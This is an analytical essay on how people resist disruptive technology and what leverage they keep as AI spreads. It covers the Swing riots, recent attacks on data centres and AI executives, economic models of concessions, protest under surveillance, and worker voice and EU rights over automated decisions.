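The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 followed across 45 counties. Rioters burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and attacked more than 500 threshing machines. They sent letters in the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. The army restored order, and courts sentenced 252 people to death, but the government commuted most of the sentences. The riots strengthened the campaign for electoral reform.

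Historians have blamed the riots on threshing machines, a bad harvest, strained poor relief, news of revolution in France, and the enclosure of common land, which took away the labourers' grazing. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They used newspaper advertisements from 1800 to 1830 and agricultural surveys to find where threshing machines were in use, then compared unrest across 9,674 parishes. About 26 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine had riots, compared with about 14 percent of the others.

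This difference could understate or overstate the effect of the machines. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines, which would hide some of the effect. The parishes with machines may also have been more troubled for other reasons.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used the same method as Frey and colleagues' study of robots and votes, with soil as the instrumental variable. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and in England it was hard to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with a lot of clay grew less wheat and so had less use for the machines. Farmers' fear of riots could not have affected the soil. If machines caused riots, parishes on clay should have had fewer machines and fewer riots.

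Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil made no detectable difference to unrest, which suggests that people on lighter soils were not simply more rebellious. Heavy soil was also not associated with the share of people who worked in farming or with spending on poor relief.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. By this method, each extra machine caused about six and a half riots, although the average parish had only 0.3. A simple comparison with controls gives less than 0.4 riots per machine. The estimates differ partly because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement for one, so each recorded machine may represent several unadvertised ones. Wheat districts may also have differed in ways that the soil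 test cannot rule out, such as having more labourers who depended on winter work.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to a manufacturing centre as in those farther away, probably because labourers could leave for jobs in town. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land. These comparisons are weaker evidence because they do not use the soil test, but they fit Hirschman's idea that people who can leave have less reason to protest. They also suggest that AI would cause more unrest if it removed many kinds of office work at once than if clerks could move to other jobs.

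The labourers also lost their income quickly, in one region, to a machine they could see in a nearby barn. Caprettini and Voth point out that recent technologies have mostly displaced smaller groups more gradually, and that unrest over technological unemployment has so far been rare.

### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

*The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, published by the risk consultancy RANE in September 2025, reported only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure such as data centres. Two months later, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, near Paris, according to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026). In January 2026, an arson attack on power cables in Berlin cut electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. An anarchist network called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and gave data centres' demand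 for power as one of its reasons.

The incidents that drew the most attention happened in the United States that April. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". On 10 April a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman was not hurt. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he went to OpenAI's headquarters after the attack and threatened to burn it down and kill people inside. In June the authorities foiled an alleged plot against a martial arts event at the White House. The National reports that, according to the US Department of Justice, opposition to AI data centres was one of several motives.

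Threats are more common than attacks. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that online threats most often concern sabotage of data centres, but that local officials also face vicious campaigns. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* reports hundreds of threatening posts, though these made up a small part of the discussion. A threat can do harm even if nobody carries it out. A councillor who is afraid for her family may stop holding open meetings, and then peaceful opponents lose one of the few places where they can influence a decision.

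Nobody has a reliable total for anti-technology attacks. Lubrano, who studies such violence at the University of Bath, writes that there is no comprehensive database and that existing databases often file these attacks under left-wing, right-wing or environmental causes. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) attributes six incidents to supporters of Islamic State, three to anti-government beliefs and seven to personal grievances, among other motives. Under these categories, an attack on a councillor over a data centre could plausibly be attributed to either anti-government beliefs or a personal grievance.

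Counting attacks by target instead of motive would not reliably identify those aimed at AI. Protesters in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu in 2025, but The Soufan Center (2025) notes that the facility was not an AI site and links the protests to inequality, corruption and unemployment.

Still, the known incidents are very few compared with the hundreds of local groups that oppose data centres peacefully. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, also stresses that few anti-technology attacks have killed anyone, but he expects more sabotage and worries that the attack on Altman's home could inspire imitators.

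### Attackers with different motives

The people behind these incidents seem to want different things, so exclusion does not explain every case. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had warned online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction, according to investigators. He had also joined a group that campaigns to pause AI development, though the group has since distanced itself from the attack. Someone who fears extinction might object just as much to a dangerous AI system that voters had approved.

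The Indianapolis shooting seems to have come from a local grievance, but the three-word note doesn't make clear whether its author cared about noise, electricity bills or AI. Indianapolis residents also had more say than most people affected by AI, since they could vote Gibson out.

The European saboteurs mostly belong to older movements. Vulkangruppe has carried out attacks since 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT. French anarchists justified the Meudon arson by linking the site's owner to surveillance and the war in Gaza. Others admire Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign against modern technology began in 1978 and killed three people. These groups already wanted to destroy a technological or political system, and they see AI as its latest and most visible part.

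Job loss was the main grievance of the threshers and many Luddites, but it has so far played little part in the reported motives. It does appear in threats. The Soufan Center found online calls to destroy data centres before they could take away people's livelihoods.

The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage thinks that different grievances against AI share an "accountability gap". In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), he argues that AI spreads a decision across so many people and systems that nobody clearly made it. Someone denied a benefit by an algorithm may have no official to blame, and violent people may then turn on whoever is visible, such as an executive or a councillor. He expects that as executives hire more guards, the danger will shift to local officials without guards.

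This is a plausible answer to whom people blame when software does the harm, but the April cases support it only weakly. Altman leads one of the companies that the accused man feared, and Gibson had publicly backed the data centre, so whoever attacked them did not need to look for substitutes to blame. *Beyond Misuse* presents its argument as a theory and does not test it against a set of cases. The Luddites also suggest that anger does not require a gap in accountability, since they knew which employers had cut their pay.

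### The label of anti-technology extremism

Researchers such as Lubrano use the term "anti-technology extremism" for movements whose ultimate goal is to get rid of technology. American security agencies have begun to use it too. *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, a WIRED investigation that Ars Technica republished, describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents in which the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the regional offices where police forces share intelligence warn about anti-technology extremists. According to the investigation, the documents were circulating after attacks on chief executives, during nationwide protests against data centres and amid rising concern about jobs.

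The agencies usually look for ties to known organisations, suspicious payments or loyalty to an ideology. A resident who plans to shoot at a councillor's house over a zoning decision may show none of these signs.

A label that covers both arsonists and people who dislike data centres can bring lawful critics under suspicion. Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* reports that More Perfect Union, a nonprofit journalism group, appeared in law enforcement intelligence reports for covering a data centre's effect on its neighbours in Georgia. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sees the reports as part of a long tradition of agencies singling out protest. Gadget Review compares them with the surveillance of Black Lives Matter activists who organised peaceful demonstrations.

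The researchers who study this violence largely share the concern. At a panel in Washington in July, Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warned against equating organised opposition to data centres with extremism. Lubrano also criticises the Trump administration's counter-terrorism strategy for making far-left terrorism a top priority. He writes that anarchists have carried out many of the attacks on technology but mostly damage property, and that other attackers have come from the far right or had no clear ideology.

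### Whether broad suspicion makes violence more likely

Lubrano, Veilleux-Lepage and the Counter Extremism Project all argue that treating peaceful opponents as a threat could create more violent ones. If the police watch people who speak at planning meetings, some may conclude that lawful protest is pointless. Surveys by Tausch and colleagues make this plausible because they link violence to contempt and, less consistently, to a lack of faith in ordinary politics. But nobody has tested this argument on opponents of AI.

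Evidence from armed conflicts is mixed on whether repression backfires. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation, was followed by a clear fall in attacks, and overall they found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence. Jason Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled, and found that insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter more in the shelled villages.

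Soldiers and executions also helped to end machine breaking in England, although better trade and cheaper food probably contributed. So repression can reduce violence, at least when a government is willing to be brutal. None of these cases shows what happens when a democracy keeps files on mostly peaceful campaigners. Such surveillance is far milder, but it affects many more people who have done nothing wrong.

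Suspecting everyone who opposes data centres is a poor way to find attackers. If one opponent in 100,000 is planning violence, a list of all opponents is almost useless to the police. The Counter Extremism Project recommends looking instead for evidence of a specific target and of preparation. It also recommends open approval processes, public appeals and clear human responsibility for harmful AI decisions.

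Veilleux-Lepage told the Washington panel that New York's moratorium helps to narrow the accountability gap by pausing construction while the state studies the effects on water and the environment, according to The National. He said some technology executives regard regulation as giving in to extremists, and he disagreed with them.

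## When resistance wins concessions, and how AI could change that

Frightened governments have often made concessions, and not only to violent opponents. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2001) base a theory of democracy on that fear. They describe societies where a rich elite governs and the poor have no vote but can threaten a revolution. The elite may share power to avoid losing everything.

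Revolution is an extreme use of leverage, which is people's ability to hurt those in power by withholding work, taxes, votes or obedience. The theory helps to show when that leverage is strong enough to win concessions.

### How much rulers have to concede

In the lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2024) starts by assuming that the rich receive a share θ of national income and that a revolution would destroy a share μ of the economy. He also assumes that a revolution always succeeds and that the poor then divide what remains. The poor therefore have 1 − θ of the original income if they stay quiet and 1 − μ if they revolt, so they gain from a revolt when θ is greater than μ.

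Suppose national income is 100 and the rich take 60 (θ = 0.6), leaving the poor with 40. If a revolution would destroy half the economy (μ = 0.5), the poor would end up with the remaining 50, so rulers who want to prevent it must hand over at least 10. If the revolution would destroy 70 percent, the poor would end up with 30, which is less than they have now, so rulers don't need to concede anything.

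AI could raise both the share held by the rich and μ, the fraction of the economy that a revolution destroys, with opposite effects on concessions. If AI replaces many workers and the rich take 80, the poor have only 20. With μ still at 0.5, a revolution would leave the poor 50, so rulers must concede 30 to prevent one. But μ could rise too, because rebels who seize a data centre may lack the engineers, passwords and spare chips to run it. If μ rises to 0.9, a revolution would leave only 10, so the rich can keep all 80 even though the poor have a stronger grievance than before.

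Nobody knows which number would rise faster. μ might instead fall, because a factory that runs itself could survive a change of owner better than one whose managers would flee abroad.

The simple version leaves out much of what makes revolutions difficult. Someone who stays at home while her neighbours fight may enjoy the same gains without the risk, so people need some way to organise. Revolutions can also fail. Suppose a revolution in the first example has an even chance of success, and failure leaves the poor with 30. On average they would get 40, the same as they have now, so rulers would not have to concede anything. A government that uses AI to make revolts less likely to succeed could therefore avoid concessions even if μ stayed the same.

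The model also leaves out strikes. In the same economy, a general strike that stopped all production for a month would cost the rich about 5 of their 60. If AI did nine-tenths of the work and could continue without the strikers, the strike would cost them only 0.5. But if the remaining tenth included keeping the electricity on, a few thousand power workers could still stop everything.

### Why promises are not enough

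In the fuller version of the model, people can organise only some of the time, for example during a recession, when they have less to lose. Once people can no longer organise, rulers have little reason to keep their promises.

Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten. If they stay quiet, they receive 40 a year, or 400 over the decade. If they revolt at the start, they receive 50 a year, or 500. Even if the rich gave up their whole income of 60 in the dangerous year, the poor would get only 460 over the decade, so they need a lasting concession to match what they would get by revolting. In the model, rulers can offer one by extending the vote, because voters can keep demanding a share in quiet years.

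If AI surveillance makes it harder to organise, rulers face fewer threats and make fewer concessions. But people also have less reason to trust any concessions rulers do offer, because they may not get another chance to enforce them. In Acemoglu's model, people who can rarely threaten their rulers are more likely to revolt when they can, so a government that watches everyone might face fewer but more serious crises, unless it has also made revolt hopeless.

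Companies can also go back on their promises. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025, long after the protest had died down, it dropped the pledge.

### Riots and the Reform Act

The Swing riots are an unusually good test of whether fear produces concessions, because Britain held one general election just before most of the riots and another just after them. The second, in spring 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform. The Whigs wanted to give the vote to more property owners and more seats to the growing cities, and nearly all Tories opposed this.

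Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots happened within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, then compared the constituencies' results in the 1831 election. Accounting for earlier Whig support, the power of local patrons and the local economy, they found that each additional riot nearby raised the share of seats won by reformers by 0.47 percentage points.

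Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no detectable difference, which suggests that voters reacted to what they saw for themselves. After controlling for the same factors, places that later had riots did not already favour the Whigs in 1830.

The reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. By the simplest estimate, the riots account for the rise from 42.9 to 48.1 percent. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the increase, but it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large. One of these uses walking time from Sevenoaks, near where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads. The riots probably helped the reformers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

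Members of Parliament seem to have been less afraid than voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied the vote of March 1831, when the reform bill survived in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Among members of the same party, those from areas with rural riots were no more likely to support it. Urban violence had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Some members also stood to gain from extra seats for their counties.

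These results are compatible because voters lived near the burning haystacks, while most members of Parliament did not live in the places they represented. The bill had a majority of one, so it probably needed peaceful pressure as well as fear.

The rioters did not get the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3 percent to 4–6 percent of the English population, mainly by adding better-off householders and tenants. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and his government crushed the riots while it prepared the bill. A government frightened by unrest over AI might likewise make concessions only to homeowners and professionals, whose support it needs, and leave out the clerks who lost their jobs.

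Evidence from other countries partly supports the theory. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But Haggard and Kaufman found in *Inequality and Regime Change* that only just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 involved conflict over the distribution of wealth, so rulers evidently give up power for other reasons too.

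### Why mass protest succeeds less often

Many people now try to bring down governments without weapons. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth counts 628 mass campaigns since 1900 to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. Of the campaigns that had ended by 2019, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

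Chenoweth's explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, including friends and relatives of the people rulers depend on. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on a crowd that wanted the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to resign. Some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

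The claim that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones is now in doubt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined the book that made the claim famous, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They found misreported results and estimates that changed with small, reasonable adjustments to the statistics. They conclude that the data provide no clear basis for the claim, though they do not claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth's website now lists a 2026 erratum. The raw percentages are also hard to interpret, because people may take up arms where peaceful protest has no chance.

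The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 percent in the 1990s to less than 34 percent after 2010, while that of violent campaigns fell to 8 percent. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. The 34 percent and 90 percent figures probably use different definitions.

In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the declining success of nonviolent movements more on the movements themselves than on governments. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Social media had made it easy to gather a crowd without first building an organisation that could plan a strike or negotiate, and had made participants easier to track. More than half of the nonviolent movements now had violent fringes, which tend to bring harsher repression.

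By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on the fact that security forces had become less likely to abandon their rulers. According to Harvard Magazine, governments had learned to train soldiers and police to resist sympathy for a crowd, purge officers of doubtful loyalty, and leave the worst repression to mercenaries or foreign troops. Campaigns that mobilised more than 3.5 percent of the population had almost always won before, but Bahrain's government, which received troops from Saudi Arabia, defeated one.

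None of this required AI, but autonomous weapons could go further, because they would not hold back as soldiers might when they have relatives in the crowd. Chenoweth suggests movements should try to win over business leaders if they cannot win over soldiers. The lab is also studying whether AI could help movements find weak points among a government's allies.

### Oil states and the intelligence curse

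Governments that rely on oil offer a partial test of what happens when a state needs its citizens less. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, both within and outside the Middle East. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it can make a country richer without the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

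Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been authoritarian even without oil. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general the countries did not, and some estimates suggested that resources helped democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s. After that, they found, oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

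The effect also varies between regions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. A government with oil money can pay for schools and pensions without taxing the rich heavily, so the rich have less to fear from democracy.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the argument about oil to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that governments and companies will lose their main reason to look after people once AI can do most work. They expect employers to hire fewer junior staff first, then replace more senior staff. They propose preventing AI catastrophes without concentrating control over the technology, giving ordinary people AI tools that keep them economically useful,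 and strengthening democratic institutions.

AI might be worse than oil in one respect, because oil states still need soldiers and officials, many of whom AI could replace. But the comparison is weaker in other ways, since oil money often goes straight to the state, whereas AI profits go first to companies, which can lobby against taxes or move abroad. Taxing those profits also means taxing some of the richest people in the country. Dunning's reasoning then leads to the opposite conclusion, because AI's owners would have more to fear from voters than landowners in an oil state do.

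The oil debate is also mainly about whether dictatorships become democracies, and it provides much weaker evidence that established democracies decay when they find a new source of money. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides better evidence on AI itself. They combined Chinese government contract records with news-based data on local unrest. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area.

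People are more likely to protest on a fine day, so the researchers tested the technology by comparing how much unrest good weather produced in places with more and less facial recognition. Good weather produced less unrest where authorities had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers. The spending that unrest prompted therefore helped to fund better AI, which made later unrest less likely.

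This is strong evidence that AI can already reduce visible protest, at least under a government that faces few legal limits. It does not show that people became more content. News reports may also miss protests that censors hide, and they don't record the kind of foot-dragging and private contempt that James Scott found in a Malaysian village.

Protesters in China kept some leverage despite surveillance. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many cities protested against strict Covid controls. Police used phone data and cameras to track down participants and arrested some of them, but within two weeks the government had abandoned most of the controls. The virus was already spreading fast and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have hastened the decision.

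### Whether people will act in time

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken strikes, soldiers' power to refuse orders, and the state's dependence on taxpayers. Today a government has to avoid badly harming the people it recruits its forces from, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Kulveit and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced state might even predict unrest and stop it before it could put any pressure on the government.

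They allow that people might object, but worry that companies replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to organise against those companies.

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts leave out most of the conflict, because they include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but omit the feedback that might slow it. The omitted feedback comes from people who interpret what is happening to them, find others who agree and organise. Many of those who now fear for their jobs are skilled professionals, who may be better at this than earlier displaced workers. He predicts a struggle with "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and does not assume that the public will win.

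He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change how they develop, use or govern it, possibly before such AI exists. If enough people believe a prediction that AI will take everyone's job, and act on that belief, they might prevent it from coming true.

Jedlička's historical examples support only part of his argument. The Luddites and the Swing rioters show that people resist, but he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also concedes that failed unrest can strengthen the existing order for decades, that a revolt may come only after a long decline, and that people could lose control permanently.

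Both sides therefore accept that people may resist and that their leverage may disappear. They disagree mainly about which will happen first. The order matters because a union that strikes while the employer still needs half its members can win protection for the other half, but the same strike wins nothing once the employer needs none of them.

Nobody can yet reliably predict when that change would happen. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates that institutions would irreversibly lose the ability to contest AI decisions within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

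The evidence so far is mixed. Opposition to data centres grew quickly, long before most people had lost any work to AI, as Jedlička would expect. But in experiments by Granulo and colleagues, people who read that AI would replace workers became less willing to engage with the politics of AI.

The two sides also disagree about competition between countries. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ. Kulveit and colleagues fear that any country that holds back on AI will fall behind and feel pressure to catch up. If they are right, workers could win a concession at home and then lose it to foreign competition.

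### The leverage that remains

A person's vote counts the same after they lose their job, so automation damages elections less directly than any other form of leverage. But voters still rely on officials to count the votes and on courts and police to enforce the result. Harvard Magazine cites a study of 96 periods of democratic decline between 1900 and 2019, nearly 70 percent of which ended in authoritarian rule. Most countries that became authoritarian, especially in the past 30 years, later turned back toward democracy. But their governments still needed people's work and obedience, so their recovery is a less certain guide to a future in which governments need neither.

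Some workers will also keep their leverage longer than others. In February 2020 hospital staff in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China because of the coronavirus. The government closed all but three of its checkpoints, and Chenoweth cites the strike as evidence of the power of essential workers. Hospitals will probably need nurses long after banks have stopped needing clerks, but Park and Tegmark's model of divided opposition suggests that nurses might not strike on behalf of clerks.

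AI companies also need land and electricity. A company refused a site by one town can look for another, but control over an electricity grid is harder to get around, so the pause on new connections in Texas was a stronger measure. Both kinds of control give less leverage once a data centre opens, and a company that already has enough data centres can wait out a refusal or a pause.

Chips are different because companies have to keep buying them. Old chips fail or become too slow to be worth running, so whoever controls the supply can make new demands each year. In Acemoglu's model, a threat that recurs often also makes promises more believable. The supply is also unusually concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

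This leverage belongs mainly to a few governments and companies, and most people can use it only by voting in a country whose government has it. Even the workers who make the chips have had mixed results. In July 2024 thousands of employees at Samsung, a major producer of memory chips, went on strike. The company said that production, much of it automated, was continuing, and the strikers returned to work without a deal. Its rival SK Hynix was earning record profits from memory for AI systems when its unions threatened to strike. In September 2025 it agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into staff bonuses, but the workers gained no say in how AI is used.

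## Whether a say or an income restores consent

SK Hynix's workers won money but no say. Governments and AI companies that want people to accept AI systems could offer either. Researchers have tested both, but rarely with an AI system that mattered to the participants, so most of the evidence comes from studies of village roads, laboratory games, company boards and cash payments.

### Direct votes in Indonesian villages

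*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) describes an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that tested the value of having a say when real money was at stake. Each village could apply to a national programme for two small projects, such as a road or a water supply. The whole village proposed one, and the women alone proposed the other.

In 32 villages, meetings chose the proposals as usual. These villages had an average population of 2,200, and about 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials or representatives of local groups. Olken randomly assigned the other 17 villages to choose by direct vote, and an average of 807 people voted, or 79 percent of those eligible. Neighbourhoods nominated the options in the same way in both groups.

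Voters chose the same types of village-wide project as the meetings did, but people in the villages that voted were much happier with the outcome. Across both projects, the share who said the choice matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher. When Olken asked, 84 percent offered their labour for the building work, compared with 70 percent in the villages that decided by meeting.

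Most of the difference remained when Olken controlled for each project's type and location and for whether it was the person's first choice, so it does not seem to come mainly from voters choosing better locations. The women's project, on which only women could vote, provides another check. Women in the villages that voted were more satisfied with it than women in the villages that held meetings, but men were not detectably more satisfied.

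The experiment compared broad participation with narrow participation and had no group without any participation. Olken interviewed people before the programme decided which projects to fund, so the survey does not measure how they felt after getting a road or failing to get one. The programme later funded only 12 of the 49 village-wide proposals. The gains were largest in poor villages and close to zero in the richest.

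Approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president did not change either. If the same happened with AI, residents who voted on a benefits office's software might accept the software without thinking any better of the government that runs it.

### People who vote against a rule

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether people behave differently under a rule they have chosen, whereas Olken measured what people said. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four, in which pairs repeatedly played a game for money. Each player got 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other player got 10. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did.

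After ten rounds, the students voted on a fine that would cut the payoff for defecting against a cooperating player from 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player who expected the other to cooperate did better by cooperating too.

Students who vote for such a fine may be more cooperative to begin with. To control for this, Dal Bó and his colleagues had a computer randomly choose whether to count a group's votes or to ignore them and impose or withhold the fine at random. The students then saw on their screens which had happened. This let the researchers compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group's votes had counted.

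Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 percent cooperated in the next round if their group's vote had imposed it, compared with 58 percent if the computer had. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 percent. These opponents cooperated more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but the effect faded.

This result weakens the case that a vote would reconcile people to AI. Voting made supporters of the rule more willing to follow it, but the people most likely to resist an AI system are those who would vote against it. Each student also had one vote in four, and so had far more reason to feel responsible for the outcome than a citizen with one vote in a million.

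### Workers on company boards

Employees in many European countries have a permanent say because the law reserves seats for them on company boards, which economists call codetermination. In German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. In larger companies they elect half, but shareholders keep the tie-breaking vote.

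*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reviews what these seats achieve. Its strongest evidence comes from a German reform that exempted corporations founded after 10 August 1994 from the one-third rule unless they grew past 500 employees. Slightly older corporations had to keep their worker representatives. Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared wages in corporations founded shortly before and after that date. They used another type of company, which the reform did not affect, to account for other differences between older and younger firms.

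The seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the estimates rule out one larger than about 4 percent. Workers' share of revenue did not change either. Companies with worker representatives invested slightly more, if anything, so the seats did not do the damage some economists had predicted. Studies of a 1991 reform in Finland and a 2015 reform in France also found small effects. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) looked at whole countries before and after such reforms and found no effect on economic results or on the quality of relations between workers and employers.

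Part of the explanation is that shareholders can always outvote the workers. Many European employers already consult their staff informally, and national unions and labour laws deal with many of the problems that board seats might solve. In a country without strong unions, board seats might matter more, or workers might be too weak to use them.

These studies mostly measure wages, investment and productivity, and Jäger and Schoefer describe the effect on workers' sense of voice and dignity as an open question. The studies therefore show that giving workers a minority of seats would probably not stop a board from replacing its clerks with AI, but they don't show whether having those seats would make the clerks resent it less.

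German works councils may be more useful to people under algorithmic management. Staff can elect a council in any workplace with at least five employees, and the employer needs its agreement on matters such as working hours and monitoring. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Like the Hollywood writers' contract, councils give workers influence over particular rules they work under every day. But only about 40 percent of German workers have a council.

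### The right to a review and the right to an explanation

The plumber has no works council at her bank, but if she lived in the European Union she would have some legal rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Under those two exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

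In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for banks to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk give the final approval. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025, the court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month. It said people must get an explanation they can understand of how the system actually used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

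In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A draft compromise among national governments appears to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, even if a human makes the final decision. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main reasons for the result, but it does not have to reconsider the decision. AI systems that judge a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the industry federation Leaseurope notes, so the plumber's refusal should qualify.

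It is less clear when she could use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have kept its original date. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

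Little is known about how often people use these rights. There is no EU-wide count of requests under Article 22 or of how many changed a decision. The best-known cases suggest that people need help to use these rights. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in those decisions. The drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, which people whose loan applications are rejected usually lack.

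A company that ignores Article 22 risks a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. But it can comply and still refuse the loan, since the reviewer only has to reconsider the case properly. Even a successful challenge may leave the rule in place for the next applicant, as with Robodebt's tribunals.

### Public input into the rules for AI

A few AI developers have asked the public what rules their systems should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution" and trained a small research model on it. Roughly half of the public's ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written for its own products. The public version put more weight on objectivity and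 accessibility, and the resulting model showed less social bias in tests.

Anthropic did not use the public's constitution for Claude, its commercial model. It later added one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities, but the participants could not make it adopt the rest.

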